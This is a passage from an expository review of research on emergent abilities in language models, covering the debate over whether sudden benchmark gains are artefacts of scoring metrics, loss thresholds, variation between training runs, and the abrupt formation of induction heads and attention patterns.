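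The largest group of examples came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers compiled it. Two members of Wei's team sorted 210 tasks by hand. They called 67 emergent. On another 58, scores improved smoothly with model size, and on 45 no model beat chance. The remaining 40 fit none of these categories, in some cases because they had too few questions. On 42 of the 67 emergent tasks, scores first rose above chance with one of the three PaLM models.

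Factors other than size also mattered. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. They warned against treating the size at which an ability appears as fixed.

### How smooth progress can look abrupt

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered another explanation. They used "emergent ability" for a gain that is both sharp and unpredictable, and argued that researchers can produce such gains by their choice of scoring rule. The argument has four steps:

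1. Suppose that a model's loss on each token of the correct answer falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, for example as (c/N)ᵃ.
2. The probability of getting a token right is then p = exp(−(c/N)ᵃ), which rises smoothly toward 1.
3. Exact match gives credit only if all m tokens of the answer are right. If errors are independent, this happens with probability pᵐ.
4. The expected number of wrong tokens is m(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises.

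For an answer of five tokens, the two ways of scoring give very different impressions of the same progress:

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact match | Expected correct answers out of 200 | Expected wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.24% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.50 | 3.1% | 6 | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 66 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 118 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 155 | 0.25 |

Between the first two rows, the average number of wrong tokens per answer falls by one, and exact match rises by only 3 percentage points. Between per-token accuracies of 0.80 and 0.95, the average falls by 0.75, but exact match rises by 45 points.

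A small test makes the curve look even more abrupt. The lowest score above zero on a 200-question test is 0.5%, so the test cannot measure an accuracy of 0.24%. A model with that accuracy would have a (1 − 0.0024)²⁰⁰, or about 61%, chance of getting every question wrong. The graph would then show zero, and a reader might conclude that the model cannot do the task. Schaeffer and colleagues add that having few large models makes the rise look steeper.

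They acknowledge that errors aren't independent. If a model gets half of the sums entirely right and the other half entirely wrong, p is 0.5, but exact match is 50% rather than the 3.1% the formula gives. Clustered errors like these make the exact-match curve less steep, so the formula probably exaggerates the effect for tasks that mix easy and hard questions.

Even so, the formula fits one famous case remarkably well. Deep Ganguli and colleagues found that accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 1% to 8% and then to 80% over three sizes of GPT-3, which Berti and colleagues cite as a striking example of a sudden breakthrough. If accuracy equals pᵐ, its negative logarithm is the total loss over the answer:

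| Parameters | Accuracy | Implied total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 1% | 4.6 |
| 13 billion | 8% | 2.5 |
| 175 billion | 80% | 0.22 |

A power law drawn through the two smaller models predicts a total loss of 0.24 for the largest, which means an accuracy of 79%, close to the observed 80%. Some of this agreement is luck. The prediction would have been 87% if the smallest model had scored 0.5%, and 71% if it had scored 1.5%. It is also easier to pick the right formula after seeing the answer. Still, the jump from 8% to 80% is about what steady progress would have produced.

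Exact-match scoring explains the shape of the curve, but not why addition improved so much faster than the prediction of ordinary text. On this curve, the loss on addition falls by 47% each time the number of parameters doubles, while Kaplan and colleagues found a fall of only 5% for ordinary text.

Multiple-choice tests involve a different kind of threshold. The usual rule gives full credit if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. With two options, a rise from 49% to 51% therefore turns a wrong answer into a right one. Zhao writes such scores in the general form

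A = P(Z > τ),

where Z is a quantity that changes smoothly with size and τ is the threshold. The score jumps only if Z crosses the threshold on many questions at about the same model size. If some questions are much easier than others, the crossings are spread out and the average score rises gradually. A threshold on each question is therefore not enough to explain a jump on a large and varied exam such as MMLU.

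### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested arithmetic in the four sizes of GPT-3 then publicly available from OpenAI, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked each model to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, and scored the same answers in two ways. Under exact match, the ability to produce correct four- or five-digit answers appeared suddenly as model size increased. Under token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, the models improved steadily. With a larger set of questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as pᵐ implies.

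Because the answers were the same under both rules, only the scoring can explain the difference between the curves, which makes this the most convincing of their tests. It is less convincing as proof that the underlying progress was smooth. The largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the one before it, and four points spaced so widely can neither establish nor rule out a jump.

Berti and colleagues object that the graph based on extra questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as one from 1% to 10%. They argue that the large gain in accuracy is still there. Their objection is fair as a description of the scores, but the mirage argument predicts that steady progress in p will produce a steep rise.

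For a broader check, Schaeffer and colleagues turned to the published BIG-Bench results. They used a score from the benchmark's creators that compares a model family's total gain with its typical step from one size to the next:

(highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared steps).

The score is negative if results get worse as models get larger. By this score, at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In Wei's hand-labelled list, the emergent cases involved only four metrics, and two of them, exact match and the multiple-choice rule, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if abilities really appeared suddenly, they should do so under every reasonable metric. But the 92% figure would mean less if the same two metrics were also used to score most of the tasks on which models improved smoothly.

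The emergence score has its own problems. According to Berti and colleagues, the analysis required a score above 100. They give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Dividing the total gain of 85 points by the median step of 10 gives an emergence score of only 8.5. An even rise over four models would score 3. The score also depends heavily on the number of model sizes, and with only three, as in the PaLM family, it can never exceed 2, however abrupt the gain. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a 2025 paper on variation between training runs, gives a companion measure called linearity, which replaces the median of the squared steps with their mean. The example scores 2.1 on linearity, and an even rise again scores 3.

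Schaeffer and colleagues also rescored LaMDA's answers to several multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. The abrupt gains disappeared under this metric. Whether that shows gradual learning depends on what counts as guessing under the Brier score, a point other researchers later disputed.

Finally, they created jumps on purpose in image networks, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed photographs and reconstructed them, with an error that fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, and for some cutoffs the count rose sharply at a particular network size. Networks that read handwritten digits or characters also seemed to improve suddenly when they got credit only for classifying a whole group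 of images correctly. The accuracy cutoff in Levi and colleagues' linear model has the same effect. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump in the scores of networks that improve smoothly, but not that the jumps in language models arose this way.

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some claimed emergent abilities appeared to be mirages, but that nothing in their paper implied that language models cannot have them. They also pointed out that with about 220 tasks, 40 metrics per task and 10 model families, chance alone could produce a few striking curves. Schaeffer went further in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, where he said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". Rescoring old results does not support this, because it shows only after the fact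 that a smooth measure exists for some tasks. A forecaster would need to know beforehand which measure to follow and what value of it matters.

### Hidden progress and remaining jumps

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. In their 2022 paper, they warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, and they calculated LaMDA's loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. On all six, the loss was already improving at model sizes where the usual score was flat. They still called the abilities emergent, because the improving loss did not straightforwardly predict when the score would rise.

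The loss can also improve without any progress on the task, because a model can become less overconfident and still be unable to tell which answer is correct. On the three multiple-choice tasks among the six, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together in smaller models and separated only at a certain size, when accuracy rose substantially. Wei and colleagues explain that the two moved together because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities to right and wrong options alike.

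On three tasks where models had to write out an answer, all of BIG-Bench's metrics rose sharply at about the same model size, including those that give partial credit. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that two of these metrics, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, are far from linear. BLEU multiplies together the overlap scores for single words, pairs, triples and groups of four, so an answer with no matching group of four scores zero, and even a perfect three-word answer can score zero. A sudden rise in BLEU is therefore weak evidence that the model itself improved suddenly.

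Stronger evidence of abrupt gains comes from a task in which models convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post replying to his critics, Wei points out that the loss on this task has a large kink. The mirage argument depends on a smooth loss, so it can't explain the kink. However, this example comes from a single model family. The kernel machine's test loss on modular arithmetic also stayed flat before dropping, but over rounds of training rather than model sizes.

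Wei gives examples of tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then improves sharply. Steady progress in p cannot produce such a curve, since pᵐ rises whenever p does. The effect of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, also reverses with scale. On math word problems, it beat direct answers only for models trained with about 10²³ FLOPs or more, and Wei notes that it made smaller models perform worse. Such a reversal makes extrapolation from small models misleading, but it need not be abrupt, because two smooth curves can cross.

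Wei also responds to the objection that the tested models are too widely spaced in size. He accepts that accuracy might rise smoothly if researchers trained a model of every intermediate size, but argues that small models would still score at chance, so extrapolating from their scores would not reveal where the rise begins. He therefore defends the claim that the gains are unpredictable but gives up the claim that they are strictly discontinuous. This is a good argument against extrapolating accuracy, though results on three-digit addition suggest that extrapolating the logarithm of accuracy can work better once a model gets a few answers right.

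### When only a complete answer counts

A smooth substitute score may measure something nobody wants. Wei's example is 15 + 23, where the user wants 38 and has little use for 37. Berti and colleagues make a similar point about token edit distance, which measures how much of the text is right rather than how well the model adds. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. An answer wrong only in the last digit has the same edit distance but is off by at most 9.

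Boaz Barak, in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), compares the situation to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply as the height approaches one metre. Many tasks have a hurdle built in, especially when they take many steps and one mistake spoils the rest. If every step must succeed independently, a task with 100 steps works out like this:

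| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

The difference between 0.6% and 90% matters to someone who needs the finished result, however smoothly the first column changes. The reply therefore supports the use of exact match as a metric, but it does not show that anything changed abruptly inside the model. Barak accepts that many abrupt curves become smooth under other metrics.

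He does defend a form of unpredictability. Before anyone has solved a complicated task, researchers may not know which steps it requires or how reliably a model can perform them. Someone could then forecast the next model's average loss exactly and still not know which new tasks it will complete. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a related criticism to Quanta Magazine, saying that the mirage paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when.

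Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence of anyone using smooth measures to predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. This was a gap in the evidence in 2023 and does not prove that such forecasts are impossible. An added difficulty with multiple-choice scores is that they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options.

Consistent with the point about usefulness, Schaeffer and colleagues say that the best metric may depend on human preferences. They know of no studies measuring whether people's own judgments have thresholds. For forecasting, they recommend using continuous metrics where possible and otherwise collecting enough test questions to measure low accuracies, both of which are compatible with caring about exact answers.

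### Thresholds in pretraining loss

The most systematic challenge to the mirage argument comes from comparing models by pretraining loss instead of size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained three transformers, with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, each on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens from the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested saved copies of each model about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on different amounts of text.

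Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 English and Chinese test sets, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. Those four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

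Size alone is a poor guide to emergence, partly because a small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less. Du and colleagues note that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less computation. They call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

They then repeated the MMLU and C-Eval measurements with continuous scores. One was simply the probability that the model gave the correct option, and it stayed flat until the loss reached the same threshold. The other was the Brier score, for which lower is better. With four options, it is

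(1 − p₁)² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²,

where p₁ is the probability of the correct option. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the questions. Consider three models, the first two of which ignore the question entirely:

| Model's behaviour | Average Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always certain of option A | 1.5 | 25% |
| Gives every option 25% | 0.75 | 25% |
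| Gives the correct option 40% and the others 20% each | 0.48 | 100% |

A model can move from the first row to the second just by becoming less confident. Only a score below 0.75 shows that it has learned to favour correct options, and the models did not score below 0.75 until the loss passed the threshold.

Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Schaeffer's rescoring of LaMDA. They suspect that the Brier scores were divided by the number of options, because otherwise one of them would be implausibly low. In that case, guessing would score 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five. By their reading of the graph, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks. If they are right, the smooth curves show the models' guesses becoming better calibrated, with the ability to do the tasks appearing only at the largest size.

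The results support abruptness only in a limited sense. Scores on the four test sets climbed gradually after the threshold, so the curves bend sharply without jumping, much as the estimate of a hidden direction in principal component analysis does. The two mathematical sets were scored only by exact match, so the mirage argument could still apply to them. It is less plausible for MMLU and C-Eval, where the probability of the correct option was also flat before the threshold. The multiple-choice format does not explain the plateau by itself, since a reading test with much the same format improved from the start.

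A threshold in loss also makes emergence more predictable once somebody has found it. If the loss with plentiful data follows L = E + (N₀/N)ᵃ and the ability appears at a loss of η, it appears at a model size of

N = N₀ / (η − E)^(1/a).

However, a small error in the loss threshold greatly changes the model size it implies. On the corrected Chinchilla curve with unlimited text, a threshold of 2.2 would correspond to 0.8 billion parameters and one of 2.1 to 2.0 billion. These figures only illustrate the sensitivity, because losses measured on different text or with different tokens aren't comparable. The formula also doesn't help with an ability that no model has yet shown. Du and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from models with a higher loss cannot predict every ability.

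Later evidence has weakened the case for a link between loss and ability. Berti and colleagues describe work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same perplexity but differed greatly on emergent tasks when the data distribution changed. Du's rule may therefore hold only for models trained on similar text.

### In-context learning as a common cause

Another explanation is that many supposedly separate abilities depend on one, in-context learning. Berti and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues tested GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon models on 22 tasks, with and without solved examples in the prompt. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than random guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions tested knowledge of Hindu mythology, which depends on memory, and the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that the apparent emergence of reasoning came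 from in-context learning, and that training models to follow instructions had not given them real reasoning ability.

This explanation alone is not enough to defend any of the three claims. It could make emergence less mysterious, because a forecaster would have to predict one general ability instead of dozens. But in-context learning could also appear abruptly as models grow, and a model that can use examples to solve a new problem is still more useful than one that can't.

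The conclusion about reasoning is now more dated than the experimental comparison. Berti and colleagues caution that later models do far better on mathematics, programming and science, so the failures of those four families are weak evidence of what language models can do now. The distinction between knowing a task and learning it from examples in the prompt still helps interpret the curves from 2022, since nearly all of them came from prompts with examples.

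### The evidence since the mirage paper

Later studies have found sharp changes under continuous measures, which a threshold in the scoring rule cannot explain. The most relevant one in Berti and colleagues' survey is by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and tested whether models learned the facts. Models below a certain size learned almost none of them. A given model also remembered essentially nothing from the biographies when they made up less than a critical share of the mixture, even after each fact had appeared thousands of times. Both thresholds were visible in the validation loss, which is a continuous measure. Gu and colleagues attribute them to how a network divides its limited capacity between the web text and the biographies.

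This is better evidence for abruptness than the benchmark curves, because the researchers controlled the training data and varied the model size. But memorising invented biographies is a narrow task. The result shows that a real threshold in size can occur in a language model, but it doesn't show that one caused the gains in arithmetic or on MMLU.

By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025), also described by Berti and colleagues, found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. They analysed public leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and for 4,569 models on six harder ones. The curves were smooth, but on three of the harder benchmarks performance declined among the largest models. However, the leaderboards pool models with different training text, designs and later fine-tuning, which can hide jumps. If ten families of models each jumped at a different size, their average would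 rise gradually.

Researchers also still disagree about which continuous score to use. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, a paper from June 2026, reports that the probability of the correct token rises sharply both during training and across model sizes. This probability is a continuous measure, but it differs from the loss. If the loss falls steadily from 7 to 1, one unit at a time, the probability goes from 0.1% to 0.2%, 0.7%, 2%, 5%, 14% and 37%, with most of the gain at the end. A sharp rise in probability therefore cannot be an effect of all-or-nothing scoring, but it is compatible with a steady fall in the loss.

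As of November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and inside networks. Much of that evidence concerns changes during a single training run, not across model sizes. The review considers it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in how the network works. Berti and colleagues likewise note that most of the 137 abilities Wei catalogued have never been tested for such a change.

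*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, another paper from June 2026, proposes a direct test. Researchers would score the same models with the original metric and a continuous one, use the smaller models to predict the size at which the original score should rise sharply, and compare that prediction with the larger models' results. A correct prediction would support the mirage argument, while a break in the continuous score would be evidence of a real discontinuity. The test would need closely spaced model sizes and several training runs at each size, since models that differ only in their random seed can score very differently.

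## Repeated training runs and interventions inside language models

Most of the curves in the dispute over benchmark gains show one training run per model size, because large runs are too expensive to repeat. But two runs with the same design and data can produce different results. The random seed determines the starting weights and often the order of the training text, so a jump in score from one size to the next could come from the added size or from a lucky seed.

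Suppose that a run which learns some task scores 90% on it, that a run which fails scores 0%, and that larger models succeed more often:

| Model | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| Medium | 50% | 45% | 0% and 90% equally |
| Large | 70% | 63% | 90% |

The average climbs by 18 points at each step, while the typical run goes from 0% to 90%. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing a single clean jump, a 21% chance of a flat line and a 30% chance of a curve that drops somewhere. Even ten runs per size give only a rough estimate, because the standard error on a 50% success rate is 16 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for 200 runs.

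### Hundreds of runs per size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained small transformers from 250 seeds per size on counting and 200 per size on addition. In the counting task, the model is given two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and has to write every number from one to the other. The test sequences were longer than any in training, so a model could master its training data and still fail the test. The counting models trained on lengths up to 30 and were tested at 60, while the addition models trained on lengths up to 35 and were tested at 40.

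At many sizes the exact-match scores were bimodal, with one cluster of runs near zero and another much higher. The researchers also drew a separate scaling curve for each seed. On counting, the curve for seed 93 jumped abruptly, while the curve for seed 205 was almost straight. These were the extremes among 250 seeds, so they show what can happen by chance, not what usually happens. Because the same seed produces unrelated starting weights at different sizes, each curve is equivalent to an ordinary study with one run per size, and two such studies could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

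On addition, the most common score jumped at a certain size. The average score, the share of runs scoring above 20%, and the average score among those runs all rose more gradually, except between two and three layers.

As the models became wider, average accuracy fell and then recovered because successful runs became rarer and then more common. The successful runs kept improving throughout. Wei had pointed to reversals like this in large language models as something that steady progress cannot produce. A changing success rate can produce one, although this doesn't show that it did so in his examples.

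Exact-match scoring could still be responsible for the two clusters, since one wrong digit makes a whole 40-digit sum count as wrong. To check, Zhao, Qin and colleagues scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which has no cut-off. An average over tokens would have hidden the failures, because most digits in a failed sum are right. The addition runs still fell into two clusters, so the mirage argument does not explain them. The counting runs are weaker evidence, because the failed ones spread into a broad hump.

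Every run fails below a certain size, which the researchers call the minimum capacity for the task. For transformers trained on addition, successful runs first appeared at three layers or, with depth fixed at six layers, at two attention heads per layer. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a study with one run per size would tend to overestimate the minimum capacity.

At the minimum capacity, a group of high-scoring runs appeared abruptly rather than separating gradually from the failures. This is the clearest case in these experiments of an ability that depends on reaching a particular size. But layers and heads come in whole numbers, so a method of addition that needs three layers in sequence would produce this break.

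### Eighty versions of a pretrained model

Hundreds of full training runs were out of reach for a large language model, so the same team approximated them with Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They took the version with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture:

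| Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% for most models |
| 10% | Near 0% for one cluster, 25% or more for the other |
| More than 20% | Around 25% or more for all models |

Guessing would score 25%, so the models that scored near 0% were failing to name an option. The gap between the clusters therefore mainly reflects whether a model had learned the answer format. Only models that scored well above 25% had recovered some of their knowledge.

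With 10% MMLU questions, the loss on the test answers was also bimodal. Hartigan's dip test measures how far a set of results lies from the best-fitting distribution with a single peak. If the true distribution had one peak, a distance as large as the one observed would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. The training loss across the 80 seeds formed one smooth peak.

With the same mixture, every model with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or more. Zhao, Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to size. But they trained the larger models for five passes over the data and the smaller ones for two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

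Larger models do not always agree more with one another. In another experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules equally well. The first rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the second moves the main clause's auxiliary. On sentences like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the second rule gives a grammatical question, most three-layer models scored around 70%, apparently mixing the rules. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%, so these had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

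In this experiment, the average over 80 seeds also jumped, from near 0% to about 80%, once a tenth of the accompanying sentences had the nested structure that favours the main-verb rule. Averaging over seeds therefore does not always make a sudden change look gradual.

### Induction heads

Another way to look for abruptness is to follow one model through its training. The best-known example comes from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a study of 34 transformers at Anthropic. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text, and it works together with a head in an earlier layer:

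1. The earlier head adds to each token's description a record of the token before it.
2. The induction head looks for a place where that record matches the current token.
3. It raises the probability of the token it finds there.

If "The Dursleys" has already occurred in a passage from Harry Potter, a second "The Durs" makes "leys" more likely. This rule works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred in the training text and so have no entry in an n-gram table.

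To measure how much a long context helps, Olsson and colleagues subtracted the loss on the 500th token of a text from the loss on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. The later token's advantage in probability therefore grew from a factor of at most 1.16 to about 1.5. This rise occurred at every size they examined except in single-layer models, which cannot form induction heads in the usual way.

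Induction heads formed during the same window, and the average training loss showed a visible bump. This is strong evidence of a real change, because the loss is averaged over many thousands of tokens and involves no cut-off. Some predictions became worse. For example, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the models predicted the first "Mrs Potter" less well than before.

Two interventions support a causal link. Olsson and colleagues changed the model design so that each token's key mixed in the previous token's key, which does the earlier head's job. One-layer models then began to benefit from long contexts, and deeper models did so sooner than before. When they removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the benefit disappeared. For their largest models, they had only 15 saved copies per run and removed no heads, so the evidence there is correlational.

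*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar result for two-layer transformers on a simpler task. The loss dropped suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed in the second layer. At the end of training, cutting the first layer's direct route to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so the first-layer heads were not producing the answers directly.

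### Fifty runs of one model family

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) made it possible to study how much timing varies between seeds, which Olsson and colleagues did not do. It added nine training runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, making ten per size with the originals. Each run lasted 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, with a copy of the model, or checkpoint, saved every 1,000 steps and more often near the start.

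Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues used these 50 runs in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They tested four simple abilities, each with a single prompt:

- copying the last item of a repeated list;
- completing a word that appeared earlier in the prompt;
- continuing a numbered list, one of the skills that Michaud and colleagues had found in Pythia when testing the quantization model;
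- naming the right person at the end of a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John hands somebody a drink, where the answer is Mary.

An ability counted as present once the model gave the correct token a higher probability than any other. On the copying prompt, all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never did. Runs of the same size acquired the ability at widely different points in training, and larger models acquired it earlier on average.

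Within a run, the correct token's probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. An interval of 1,000 steps covers about 2 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the run, so the rise was fast compared with all of training but may not have been instantaneous. Using one prompt also makes the change look sharper, because different prompts for the same ability succeeded at different times and an average over many would rise more slowly.

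### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

Probability can rise sharply while the loss falls steadily, so Baherwani and colleagues also looked inside the models. They changed how much weight an attention head gave each earlier token and left the tokens' value lists alone:

1. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that had the ability and recorded the attention weights of one head.
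2. They ran the same prompt through the checkpoint before it, which lacked the ability, but with that head's weights replaced by the recorded ones.
3. They measured how much the probability of the correct token rose.
4. After testing every head in this way, they selected the 16 with the largest effect and replaced the weights of all 16 together.

Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens in the earlier checkpoint and puts 90% on the correct token in the later one. Using the later attention pattern in the earlier checkpoint raises the correct token's share of the head's output from 10% to 90% without changing any of the network's weights.

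Replacing the attention patterns of 16 heads in the earlier network recovered most of the ability. On the copying prompt, some heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to recognisable patterns, such as attending to the previous token or the token to be copied. The rest of the earlier network could evidently already use the information that the replaced patterns provided. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that learning where to attend is the bottleneck.

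This is better evidence than a correlation between two curves, but the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they then tested. In a copying task, an attention pattern that points to the right token nearly gives the answer. The experiment shows what the earlier checkpoint lacked, but not why the model acquired it so suddenly during training. The set of heads also varies between prompts that test the same ability. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets for two copying prompts shared on average about 23% of their combined members, compared with 5% for random sets.

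### Why the right pattern takes so long to find

Text has no single correct attention pattern, so the same team built artificial tasks that do. In one task, the input is 16 random bits, and each of the 16 output bits is the parity of three of them. A one-layer transformer has to learn which three to attend to for each output. Its total loss fell in steps separated by long plateaus. In one step that the researchers examined closely, the loss on one output bit dropped just as two heads focused on its three inputs. Different seeds learned the outputs in different orders. These drops were in the training loss, unlike those in grokking.

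Adding a bonus to the attention scores for the correct inputs eliminated the plateaus. With eight relevant bits per output, the transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus and finished in under 1,000 with it.

A second task used rows of coloured cells in which a cell's next colour depends on itself and its two neighbours. Longer rows made this simple pattern harder to find. With 512 cells per row, no model made any progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus, but the bonus cut the plateau to about 100 steps at every row length. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and Lampinen, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a solvable model, in which shorter sequences and repeated data speed up the learning of narrowly focused attention.

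More attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately, so extra heads raise the chance that one of them finds the pattern. If each head had a 1% chance of finding it in any 1,000 steps, the average wait would be about 13,000 steps with 8 heads and under 4,000 with 32, and individual waits would vary widely in both cases. This would explain why the timing is random and why larger models succeed earlier. However, adding layers made the parity task harder, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed to solve it, so size alone does not explain the results.

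The difficulty also depends on the type of network. MLP-Mixer, which uses a fixed table of learned weights instead of attention to combine positions, learned the parity task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the coloured cells. At least some of the abruptness is therefore a property of transformers on particular tasks, not of deep networks in general.

### When abrupt learning is predictable

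Induction heads form abruptly, but their timing follows a formula. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of weight updates before they begin to form is about

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in each batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With Pythia's larger batches and longer sequences, it gives about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, and the timing was nearly the same for three seeds in each of six settings.

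A change can therefore be abrupt within a run and still be predictable before the run starts. The timing was random in Baherwani's tests, and the difference may come from how often training rewards each ability. Repeated phrases are common in ordinary text, so almost every batch rewards induction heads, whereas few sentences require a model to work out who received a drink. The studies also used different measurements. Aoyama and colleagues averaged a head's attention over repeated random sequences, while Baherwani and colleagues recorded when one answer first ranked top.

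Longer sequences lower the number of updates in this formula. By contrast, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time until an induction head emerges in a minimal model grows with the square of the context length. The opposite results could be because longer stretches of real text contain more repeated phrases.

Larger models may learn faster only up to a moderate size. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and found that abilities appeared after similar amounts of text at most sizes. On the sentences about John and Mary, models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest learned about as slowly as the 160-million-parameter model. The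 study had only one run per size, so some of this pattern could be due to chance.

### What averages hide

Scores on whole benchmarks vary much less between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues compared final accuracy on each of the four tests where all the models beat chance. They found only two unusual runs among the 50, both of them 410-million-parameter models with spikes in the training loss. Yet runs with similar scores often gave different answers to the same question. Their agreement settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

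These findings are consistent if a benchmark draws on many skills. The standard deviation of benchmark scores between runs is 50 percentage points if the benchmark tests a single skill that each run has a 50% chance of learning, and 5 points if it tests 100 such skills, independent and equally weighted. The average score can therefore be stable even when runs differ widely, at random, on particular tasks.

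Training runs can also differ in ways that the loss does not show. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of Pythia models trained from five random seeds. The models grew more alike until about step 256, while they were mostly learning how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, even though every model's loss kept falling. Larger models slowly became more alike again, starting at about the time induction heads form. The smallest never did, and on rare words the models ended up less alike than before training.

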